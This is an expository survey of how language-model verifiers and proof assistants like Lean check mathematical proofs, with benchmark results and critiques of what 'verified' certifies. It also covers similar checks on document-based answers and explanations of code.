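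The sample is also very small. A checker that catches only 75% of such errors would catch all ten about 6% of the time. Three false rejections among 11 sound proofs are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 61%. Running each method three times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since the proofs are the same each time.

Another problem is that solutions to the First Proof questions were already online. Sun discarded any run whose log showed that the model had come across them. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included material about these questions. That is plausible, but a holistic judge with a good prompt may also be good enough for these proofs.

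### A premise that specialists take for granted

One of the agent's three false rejections was of Aletheia's other answer to question 7. The question concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of group that describes continuous symmetries. The proof requires the subgroup to be *linear*, meaning its elements can be represented faithfully as matrices. The question doesn't include this condition. Specialists in this area assume it by convention, but under the general definition some of these groups are not linear.

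The agent looked for "the subgroup is linear" among the premises and didn't find it. It did not add the assumption itself, so in all three runs it failed to verify the proof.

This looks just like the error in the n = 15 proof, but the two claims have different scopes. The n = 15 claim explicitly covers every whole number greater than 1, so the primality condition really is missing. The person who set question 7 meant only linear groups. A verifier can't infer this from the logic of the proof and needs information about how people in the field use the term.

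Sun then gave the agent the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, and the agent verified the proof. It marked one step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict that step. At the re-examination stage, it re-read the source, found that the theorem was about a different construction, and withdrew the objection. It isn't clear that the agent would have succeeded with the linearity assumption alone.

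The other two false rejections were answers to question 10, which describes a matrix as positive semidefinite. The proofs divide by entries on the matrix's diagonal. Experts assume these are positive, as they typically are in applications, but the stated condition allows zeros. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0 and zeros elsewhere is positive semidefinite, but the proofs cannot divide by its second diagonal entry. The agent's objection is correct for the question as worded, although an author could answer it in one line.

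A conditional verdict would be more useful here, as it is when the verifier can't consult a source. The verdict could be that the proof is sound if the subgroup is linear, or if the diagonal entries are positive. A specialist could settle either condition in seconds. Sun similarly suggests that the agent should ask an expert when it meets an ambiguity of this kind.

False rejections will matter more as solvers improve, because when fewer proofs are flawed, a larger share of a checker's rejections are wrong. If only one proof in ten were flawed, a checker with the same error rates as Sun's agent would be wrong in about 71% of its rejections.

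### Training a checker to be less strict

Models can also be too strict when checking less specialised mathematics. Kong and colleagues traced nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections on AdvancedMathBench to excessive strictness. When models also had to give the right reason for a rejection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 of those tested, at 65.1. These scores date from July 2026 and don't cover the newest models.

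Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker, starting from a fairly small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of its training.

| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
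| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks, rejecting on any objection | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Most of the expert-labelled proofs contained errors, so the checker learned to reject too many proofs. To add correct examples, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. With these added, the checker accepted 81% of sound proofs, up from 57%, while its error detection fell by less than three percentage points.

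This is the most promising remedy for over-strictness in these studies, but the test may overstate how well it works, because the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems. It may also be harder to apply to research, because there may be few examples of a small field's conventions to train on, whereas undergraduate conventions appear in thousands of textbooks.

### Finding known errors in papers

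Barkallah and colleagues tested checkers on errors that authors had acknowledged in their own research papers. When authors update a paper on the preprint server arXiv, they can add a comment about what changed, and some comments report that a particular lemma was wrong. The team searched papers posted from 2023 to 2025 and confirmed cases by hand to build ArxivMathGradingBench, a set of 100 papers with 109 acknowledged errors. The errors vary in importance. One author wrote that the main results were unchanged, while another no longer knew whether the main result was true.

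A checker reads the whole paper and lists where it finds errors. The team used GPT-5.4 mini to compare a holistic judge with block verification, their method of rewriting a proof as modules and checking each one. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the acknowledged errors. At every number of runs, block verification found more of these errors than the holistic judge and reported fewer errors that matched none of them. On a subset of 35 papers, it also outperformed the holistic judge with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4.

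The precision figures from this test are lower bounds, because the list contains only errors that the authors disclosed. If a checker reports four errors in a paper and one of them is on the list, its measured precision is 25%. But if two of the other three are real errors that nobody has acknowledged, its true precision is 75%.

This reasoning applies only to the location of an error, not to the explanation. A checker that names the right lemma gets credit even if its objection is nonsense, so the share of reports that correctly explain the error could be lower than the measured precision. The set also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, which may be harder to find than the ones it includes.

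To test the explanations too, the team built FirstProofGradingBench from the referee reports on First Proof's second batch. They dropped one system whose solutions each contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors. For each error, the benchmark records the faulty passage and what is wrong with it. A checker gets credit only if another model judges that its objection matches this description.

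This time they used GPT-5.5, which could search the web for cited definitions and theorems. They blocked the First Proof website and GitHub so that it couldn't find the referee reports. Both methods first checked that the solution addressed the assigned problem, a sensible precaution because one system in the second batch had tried to prove the opposite of a true statement.

| Method | Errors found in one run (recall) | Reported errors that matched (precision) |
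| --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic judge | 54% | 76% |
| Block verification | 66% | 77% |

The gap in recall is about three of the 24 errors. Further runs raised block verification's recall to 71% but hardly improved the holistic judge's.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' lists as complete, so they regard the precision here as directly measured. The measured figure may still be somewhat too low, since expert markers of olympiad proofs have missed real errors. The set has only three sound proofs, too few to measure false rejections. The team dropped the solutions on which referees disagreed, which probably removed many of the cases where a gap or convention was open to argument.

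### Limiting false rejections

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that is designed to reject as many flawed proofs as possible while keeping the share of sound proofs it rejects below a fixed limit. One agent breaks the proof into parts and proposes possible errors, including doubtful ones. Another examines each proposed error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on the observation that models can confirm an error more easily than they can find one.

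In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), one of OSVerify's developers, reports the system's results on 59 flawed and 35 sound solutions to First Proof problems. OSVerify used gpt-oss-120B, chosen because it is weak relative to the problems, and the limit on false rejections was 5%.

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Holistic judge, one check | 0% |
| Vote over 16 checks | 35.9% |
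| OSVerify | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, with extra training for the agent that confirms errors | 62.3% |

The holistic judge scores zero because it could stay within the 5% limit on false rejections only by passing every proof. With 35 sound proofs, that limit allows one false rejection, so relabelling a single proof could change these figures considerably.

OSVerify's confirming agent also worked well with block verification. On Hard2Verify, with no false rejections allowed, block verification caught none of the flawed solutions on its own and 92.6% of them when the agent filtered its objections. This agrees with Barkallah and colleagues' finding that raw objections from module checks are unreliable until another model call has reviewed them.

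### Sections that pass separately and fail together

A checker can judge each step correctly and still miss a mismatch between two sections, just as it can overlook an omitted case or a term that changes meaning. Suppose section 3 proves a bound for n ≥ 100, and section 6 applies "the bound from section 3" to n = 10. The checker finds a valid proof in section 3, and if it reads section 6 with only a short summary of the bound, it finds nothing wrong there either. The error appears only when someone compares the two sections.

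In STELLAR COLOSSEUM, a system designed by Lin and colleagues, a local reviewer first checks each section of a proof against its assigned task and the sections it depends on. If a section fails, the solver tries it again using the reviewer's objections and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. Once every section has passed, several reviewers independently carry out a final review of the whole proof.

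The system rejects the proof if any of these final reviews finds a concrete fatal defect, rather than taking a vote. If two sections don't fit together, the review must name the section that supplies the result and the one that uses it. The solver can then strengthen the earlier section or weaken the later claim. If the defect undermines the whole strategy, the system goes back to looking for another approach.

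Of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% alone and 54.0% as part of this system, according to an automatic grader that had the reference proofs. Lin and colleagues did not test the system without its final review, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from that review.

One experiment compared two ways of choosing between two proofs of each theorem, one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other by Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the choice depended on 3.1 Pro's own verifier, 64.7% of the chosen proofs were correct. In the second method, 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the 3.1 Pro proof, and the system kept that proof if at least five critiques approved it. With this method, 71.0% were correct. A perfect choice would have reached 77.3%. The improvement may come from using a different model as the checker, from the repeated critiques, or from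 both.

### Reports from working mathematicians

Mathematicians have also begun to use these checks in their own work. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of these findings were counterexamples to published theorems.

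One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly. According to its response, the theorem still seemed to hold once this was fixed. A co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, which is independent evidence that the objection was right.

Castillo-Ramirez values the method mainly because its objections are quick to check. Given an AI's explanation of why a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can check it in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. This is a good argument for having journals run such checks at submission, as Castillo-Ramirez proposes, provided that referees examine the objections.

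The report gives much less evidence of how reliable the checker is. If only 55% of its objections were correct, it would still get five out of five about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that nobody knows how many mistakes it missed in the other papers, so a paper with no reported errors may still contain some. In the one case described in detail, the checker was asked to check the paper but not to give a verdict on each step, so this is not evidence for step-level verification in particular.

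Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints OpenAI had released on central problems in several fields. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A paper can therefore fail a strict check of its steps even when its theorem is true and its proof can be repaired.

In another case, Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places and suggested fixes. In a third manuscript, OSVerify found a serious error that an earlier AI review had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify found another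 error that invalidated it.

These cases show that a real error can remain even after a dozen reviews by strong models find nothing wrong, but not how often OSVerify misses errors or how many of its objections experts dismissed. Its developers also chose which cases to describe, and Liu doesn't say whether the competing reviews used as much computation. A fair comparison would require running the methods on the same papers with the same amount of computation and having experts judge every objection.

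## Comparing model checkers with proof assistants

Unlike a language model, a proof assistant applies fixed rules to a formal proof, so confident wording has no effect on the result. Comparing its results with a model's therefore shows which errors the model misses. But few people or models write arguments in a formal language, and whoever translates an argument into one has to decide what the argument means.

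### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Most of the systems in this section use the proof assistant Lean. Its users write a proof as a script of *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "apply this theorem". According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, running the script produces a *proof term*, an explicit version of the proof in Lean's underlying logic, which a small program called the *kernel* then checks. The kernel accepts the proof only if every part of the term follows the rules of the logic and the statement it proves matches the theorem the user stated. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces.

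Step 3 of the n = 15 proof would fail this check. Lean's version of Euclid's lemma takes a proof that n is prime and a proof that n divides a product, and returns a proof that n divides one of the factors. The assumptions supply the proof of divisibility but not the proof that n is prime, so the term can't be completed.

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims about Lean, mentions a past soundness bug, the kind that can let a proof assistant accept an invalid proof. To guard against such bugs, anyone can export a proof term and run it through a separately written checker, such as Nanoda.

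### Judges that supply the missing rule

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges with a formal check on logic puzzles. They generated 900 puzzles from logical formulas and turned each into a story about, for example, a research team and its funding. Solvers then wrote proofs in ordinary language, citing the premises of each step. For the formal check, a language model translated each step back into formulas, and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs automatically, tested whether the cited premises implied the step's conclusion. Prover9 is not a proof assistant like Lean, but both take only formal input, so prose has no effect on either.

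In one puzzle, a solver used two facts, which can be shortened to "operational" and "dispensers", to conclude "controlled". The puzzle contained a rule linking them:

operational ∧ dispensers → controlled.

The solver didn't cite this rule. Without it, both facts could be true and "controlled" could still be false, so the cited premises don't establish the conclusion. Prover9 rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues attribute the acceptance to the judges filling in the missing rule themselves, from the puzzle or general knowledge.

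The judges' verdict is easier to defend than Wu and colleagues suggest. The missing rule was among the puzzle's premises, so the conclusion was true, and a verifier that may use every available premise could reasonably pass the step. The step fails only under the stricter standard that it must cite everything it uses. Filling in a missing rule is harmful when the rule appears nowhere in the problem. For example, a judge that fills in "n is prime" at step 3 of the n = 15 proof accepts a proof of a false claim.

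Judges also rejected valid steps. One step had three premises: either A or B holds, A rules out an infection, and B rules it out too. The conclusion that there was no infection was valid, but the step combined several inferences in one line. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it. When the same model only had to translate the step, Prover9 confirmed that it was valid.

The table shows how often each checker disagreed with human annotators, who were four of the paper's co-authors.

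| Checker | Disagreed about a step | Disagreed about a whole proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, as judge | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash translating for Prover9 | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating for Prover9 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The model in the first and last rows was wrong about more than one step in five as a judge, even with reference solutions, and roughly one in 80 as a translator. These rates combine false acceptances and false rejections, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many errors came from judges filling gaps. But drawing a conclusion from too few premises was one of the solvers' most common errors, so judges had many opportunities to fill gaps.

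The puzzles are also unusually well suited to translation into formulas, because each one started as a set of formulas and the translator was given examples of formulas paired with matching sentences. Ordinary mathematical prose has no original formulas to recover.

### Translating one step at a time

Several systems divide the work in a similar way for mathematics. One language model translates a step into a formal statement, another tries to prove it, and a proof assistant checks the proof. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied this to solutions that a solver had already finished. GPT-4o wrote a Lean theorem for each step, with the step's starting point as the assumption and its result as the conclusion. A small prover model then made up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each of 43,652 steps ended in one of four outcomes:

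| Outcome | Steps | What it may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check needed | 12,843, together with the next row | The step only repeats or summarises something |
| Translation failed | | The step is hard to express in Lean, as geometry often is, or the translator wrote invalid code |
| Translated and proved | 25,017 | The translated statement is true |
| Translated, but no proof found | 5,792 | The step is false, the translation is wrong, or the prover wasn't good enough |

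The last outcome doesn't show that a step is false. A search can fail because the prover ran out of attempts, or because the translator turned a true step into a statement that nobody can prove. Suppose x is a length, and a solver goes from x² = 9 to x = 3. If the translator omits "x is positive", the Lean statement is false, because x could be −3.

The outcomes only weakly indicated whether a solution's final answer was right. The final answer was right for 56.7% of proved steps and 40.4% of steps for which no proof was found. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict from the sequence of outcomes whether the final answer was right, rather than rejecting solutions with unproved steps. They combined the network's score with that of a PRM. When used to choose the best of five answers by Llama 3.1 to competition problems, the combined score was right 60.0% of the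 time, compared with 58.1% for the PRM alone.

A proved step can also be less reassuring than it seems. In one of their examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean proof assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price and derives the same answer. If the solver had misread the problem and taken the sale price to be 60% of the original, a faithful translation would assume 0.6 instead, and Lean would confirm an incorrect original price of $24.

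*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the uncertainty about failed searches by trying to prove both the statement and its negation. It labels each step proved, disproved or undecided. For step 3 of the n = 15 proof, a prover could prove the negation with the counterexample n = 15, a = 4 and b = 1. The solver calls the checker while writing, so it can abandon a disproved step before building on it. HERMES stores the steps that pass, and later translations can use them as assumptions.

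Across three solvers and four sets of problems, HERMES raised the average share of right answers from 57.2% to 65.0%. Ospanov and colleagues describe this as a 23.4% improvement, which appears to be the average of the relative gains on each set. That average gives a lot of weight to the hardest problems, where a rise from 4.3% to 6.6% counts as a gain of more than 50%.

To catch bad translations, HERMES turns each Lean statement back into English and has a model compare it with the original step. But people who reviewed a sample found only 86% of the translations faithful on one set of problems and 80% on a harder set. Any proof or disproof of the other translations applied to a different claim from the solver's.

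*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks a proof one sentence at a time with Isabelle, another proof assistant. Sentences that pass stay verified, so only those that fail need another attempt. With the small model Llama 3 8B as translator, StepProof fully verified 27.9% of solutions to school-level word problems in up to ten attempts. A method that translated the whole solution at once verified 25.3% in up to 64 attempts.

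The solutions in this test were correct, so anyone who treated "not verified" as "wrong" would have rejected 72% of them. In about half of the solutions, no sentence passed. A stronger translator would do better, but some sentences contain nothing to prove, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case." When Hu and colleagues edited 100 number theory proofs to remove such sentences and put the rest in logical order, the share that StepProof fully verified rose from 6% to 12%.

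*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) translates the problem and its proposed answer into Lean instead of translating the individual steps. A solver proposes an answer, and a second model writes a Lean theorem stating that the answer is correct. A *statement judge*, also a language model, then compares the theorem with the original problem. If the judge accepts the theorem, a prover tries to prove it, using the solver's reasoning as a plan. If the proof fails, another judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or have the solver try again.

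With this method, four solvers each correctly answered all 93 problems from three recent competitions. Without it, the smallest solver had answered 74% correctly. Much of the benefit comes from feedback. This solver eventually found answers with proofs that Lean accepted for all six problems of the 2026 IMO, but when the prover made fresh attempts without seeing the earlier errors, it succeeded on only one.

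### When a correct proof fails the formal check

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) applied formal checking to proofs by students in an advanced linear algebra course, who typed them or uploaded photographs of handwritten ones. Language models split each proof into small claims, translated them into Lean, tried to prove them, and explained Lean's response in English. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct and 24 correct but unfinished, and found errors in the other 57.

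LeanSide rarely passed a flawed or unfinished proof. However, it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs (20%) as containing an error, and another four as incomplete. It wrongly rejected only 4% of the correct single claims that it had translated faithfully, but as with model verifiers, a low error rate per step adds up over a whole proof.

These false rejections came from the language models around the kernel. To respond quickly, LeanSide used fast models and a library of lemmas for the approaches the researchers expected. If a student took an unusual route, the prover sometimes failed to prove a valid claim. Students also left out details that people in the course took for granted. One might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stood for matrices of certain sizes, and the translator might treat them as ordinary numbers. A model verifier makes a similar mistake when it rejects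 a research proof over a condition that specialists leave unstated.

Translation can hide errors too. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of the students' 1,038 correct claims (2%) but 22 of their 117 wrong ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that left the matrices with incompatible sizes. Such a claim can't be expressed in Lean, and the translator was set to revise its code until Lean could read it. It therefore corrected the student's mistake, although its instructions were to preserve errors. A model can also correct mistakes when it rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language, but that format doesn't force it to.

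LeanSide showed students an English version of each translation next to their own step. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations, though none knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. An author can therefore catch many bad translations without reading formal code.

### What the kernel doesn't certify

Leang and colleagues ran Magenta on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME without its statement judge, which compares the formal statement with the problem. Lean accepted proofs for 11 problems, but five of them certified a wrong answer. Those five proofs established their formal statements, but the statements didn't match the problems. With the judge in place, Lean accepted 19 proofs, all with right answers.

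That is strong evidence that the comparison matters, but 19 cases are too few to show that the judge is reliable. Even if 15% of the statements it approved led to wrong answers, it would still get 19 out of 19 about one time in 20. The certificate can therefore be trusted only as far as a language model can be trusted to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) separates three questions that people tend to run together when they call a proof "verified":

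| Layer | Question | Who answers it | Cost as the number of results grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid derivation | Does the kernel accept the proof? | A machine | Falls towards zero |
| Faithful statement | Do the formal statement and its definitions mean what the original question meant? | An expert in both the mathematics and the formal language | Roughly constant per result |
| Significance | Does the result matter? | The mathematical community | Rises |

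The paper argues that machines can't take over the last two layers even in principle. Recent experience is less clear-cut for faithful statements. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated the main results of 50 papers into Lean and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the translations and found errors in 11, which the team confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

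Models can therefore find mistranslations that human reviewers missed, although people still decided which objections were right. Mistranslations are common. Formal Conjectures, a large public collection of open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements in early October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to mistranslations.

Many mistakes involve conventions. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers so that subtraction always gives a natural number. The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because the left-hand side equals 1 when n = 0. A mathematician would probably read the minus sign as ordinary subtraction and see nothing wrong.

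A faithful formal statement doesn't show that the original argument was sound. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) calls a formal version *statement-faithful* if it has the same objects, assumptions and conclusion as the original claim, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for checking whether a result is true, but checking whether the written proof works, as a step-level verifier tries to do, requires both.

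In Magenta, Lean accepted proofs for all six IMO problems, but Leang and colleagues found that the solver's written explanations didn't fully match the proofs. They added another judge to look for incomplete explanations. A reader who sees "verified in Lean" next to such a solution may wrongly assume that Lean checked the written steps.

### Reading a claim that a proof was checked in Lean

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, somewhat under half of them with Lean code. Authors have since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean may have kept such errors out of the papers that used it, since its kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but the retractions are weak evidence of this. More than half of the papers had no code, so all three retractions would come from that group about one time in five even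 if retractions had nothing to do with Lean. The evidence is weaker still if the three papers shared a single mistake.

Xena explains what a reader should check before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it, starting with the theorem as stated in the code. The post gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, so this mistake is less dangerous than one that makes a statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

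The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena calls the corollary itself impressive. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

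The next check is whether the code compiles, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code, and compiling them took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *ProofVMM* (2026), summarising an analysis by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, adds that the code must prove exactly the intended theorem and pass an independent kernel. Exactness matters because a script can contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean provisionally accept a statement without proof, or introduce new axioms. Magenta rejects any proof that does either.

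Software can automate much of this. Lean's comparator checks that a proof establishes the statement as written. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the comparator doesn't check whether the statement is faithful to its source. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds an AI review of faithfulness, but according to its policy, this is no substitute for expert review.

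Reading the statement can take a lot of work when it depends on new definitions. The company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean using Tau Ceti, a library of code written by AI. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. An audit needs to cover only the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. But Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked those definitions carefully. The work of checking a statement may not grow with the number of results, but it varies enormously from one result to another.

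Xena considers the proof itself to be the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one of the exceptional groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument doesn't work for every mistake, because a definition so broad that it covered every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. Tau Ceti's maintainers treat AI-written definitions as untrusted at first, and gain confidence in them from adversarial review and from later results that build on them.

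*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reaches a similar view of an earlier OpenAI collection, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. The audit treats Lean's kernel as a strong check on the derivations, but leaves people to establish what the formal statements mean. It also asks reviewers to say which arguments they reconstructed themselves and which results they took from the literature. The same information could also help readers of the October release, especially with the roughly 400 papers that have no Lean code, for which they can check only the written proof.

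## Beyond mathematics: evidence, code, law and science

In mathematics, a step follows if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Few arguments outside mathematics meet that standard, so anyone checking them step by step first has to decide what counts as support.

| Kind of argument | A step is acceptable if | What the text alone can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer drawn from documents | The supplied documents support it | Whether the documents are true |
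| Explanation of a program's behaviour | The code does what the step claims | What code outside the supplied excerpt does |
| Legal judgment | The facts and the law support it | Points on which competent judges disagree |
| Scientific explanation | It explains the observations better than its rivals do | Rivals that nobody has listed |
| A model's account of its own conduct | It describes what produced the action | Whether that process took place |

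The cases run roughly from the most checkable to the least, but they overlap. A lawsuit can depend on a sum that a program can recompute, and a claim about a program can depend on code that nobody has supplied.

### Answers drawn from documents

Suppose the question is "For which film did Lauren Bacall's husband win his only Oscar?" According to one supplied passage, Humphrey Bogart won an Oscar for *The African Queen*. According to another, Bogart and Bacall starred together in a radio series. The answer *The African Queen* is right, but neither passage mentions that the two were married. Their marriage is a hidden premise, even though it is widely known.

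The example comes from *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), which is unrelated to the Lean-based Safe of Liu and colleagues. The solver writes one step at a time, and each step must be a single fact that links two things, such as "Bogart – won an Oscar for – *The African Queen*". A separate verifier accepts the step only if the supplied passages support both things and the link between them. It checks first for steps that repeat earlier ones or do not advance the argument, then for unsupported facts, faulty inferences and finally a wrong conclusion. If it finds a problem, it describes the error and suggests a correction, and the solver rewrites the step before continuing.

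The verifier is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on about 11,500 examples, most of which contain a planted error. Kwon and colleagues tested it with five solvers on 3,000 questions, each with ten passages, some of them irrelevant. On average, the solvers answered 76.7% of the questions correctly with no checking, 75.2% when they checked their own steps, and 85.6% with SAFE.

Detecting errors accounts for only part of that gain. Kwon and colleagues also tested three of the solvers with only a description of each error, without the suggested correction. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.4%, compared with 86.0% when the solvers received both. A suggested correction can steer the solver towards the answer, so the verifier is helping to solve the problem as well as checking the steps. The five solvers ranged from 67% to 81% on their own, but all reached between 84% and 86% with SAFE, which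 also suggests that their final accuracy depended heavily on the verifier.

These results apply to questions that can be answered from the passages. Before the test, a language model screened the question sets and flagged 3% to 14% of each as unanswerable from the text, including the question about Bacall's husband. In another case, the answer key gave a film director's nationality as Lebanese, although the passage described her as Palestinian. The screening also removed some good questions.

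When a premise is missing, looking it up may be more useful than rejecting the step. In a smaller test, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when the evidence was incomplete. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it.

SAFE doesn't check whether the passages are true. If a newspaper article gives the wrong winner of an election, a step that repeats the article's claim will pass.

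### Explanations of code

A program's code determines what it does, so claims about its behaviour are either true or false. But people often show a model only a few functions from a large program, and whether a claim is true may depend on the rest.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a "use-after-free" bug, in which a program releases a piece of memory and later tries to use it. The bug is in a function that removes an entry from a cache. The function releases the entry's memory and then reads the entry's name for a log message. A language model correctly reported a use-after-free bug but placed it at an earlier, harmless line, because it wrongly concluded from an outdated comment that the memory was already free by then. A holistic judge accepted this explanation, although a programmer who followed it would repair the wrong line.

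The VERA system has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. In it, the model lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how the state of each piece of memory changes along each path through the code, identifies which types of bug are present, and gives a verdict. VERA then checks the record for eight kinds of error. An ordinary program does most of these checks by comparing parts of the record with each other or with the code. A language model checks for unsupported assumptions and for errors about *aliases* (different names for the same piece of memory).

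The fixed layout also makes it easy to plant errors. Hu and colleagues used a program to alter records in which VERA had found no errors, adding records with only minor errors when there were too few clean ones. The program made changes such as deleting a variable, reversing two state changes or flipping the verdict. They then compared VERA with a plain staged judge, a language model that looks for the same eight kinds of error without help from a program. The table shows the results for 711 altered records about use-after-free bugs, with GPT-4.1 as the language model in both methods.

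| Kind of error | Example | Caught by VERA | Caught by the staged judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong scope | The record leaves out a variable | 53% | 62% |
| Unsupported assumption | It assumes what another function does from its name | 33% | 34% |
| Wrong state change | It marks memory as free before the code releases it | 100% | 0% |
| Alias error | It marks memory as free under one name but not another | 17% | 17% |
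| Omitted step | It skips an operation that releases memory | 59% | 16% |
| Invented path | It follows a route that the code doesn't contain | 100% | 68% |
| Reliance on dead code | It cites a line that can never run | 91% | 35% |
| Inconsistent verdict | It identifies a bug but concludes that the code is safe | 100% | 100% |

VERA's advantage comes from the programmed checks. In the two categories where it relies on GPT-4.1, it does no better than the staged judge. One of these is unsupported assumptions, the closest equivalent to hidden premises in mathematics. Theoria's judges caught most of the planted hidden premises, but Theoria used a much newer model and a different format, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

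The programmed checks also raised almost no false alarms. A staged judge that used Mistral Large 3 instead of GPT-4.1 caught at least 96% of the errors in every category except aliases, but its false alarm rate reached 22% in one of those categories. When the same model judged ordinary prose explanations, it reported an omitted step in 97% of them, so it may have caught the planted omissions by flagging nearly everything.

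VERA's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because some of the planted errors closely match what the program checks for. For example, it detects invented paths by looking for any path that the trace uses but the record never declared, and two of the three ways of planting an invented path create that mismatch. A model that declared a nonexistent path and then used it consistently would pass this check.

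Hu and colleagues also ran VERA on unaltered records from six models. Among records with the right verdict, 64% failed the check for an inconsistent verdict, compared with 59% of those with the wrong one. Errors in state changes appeared in 39% of both groups. A right verdict therefore did not indicate a sound explanation, which is less surprising given that the models' accuracy was often close to chance. In a separate manual review of prose explanations, four models classified 46% to 60% of functions correctly, on a set where half were vulnerable.

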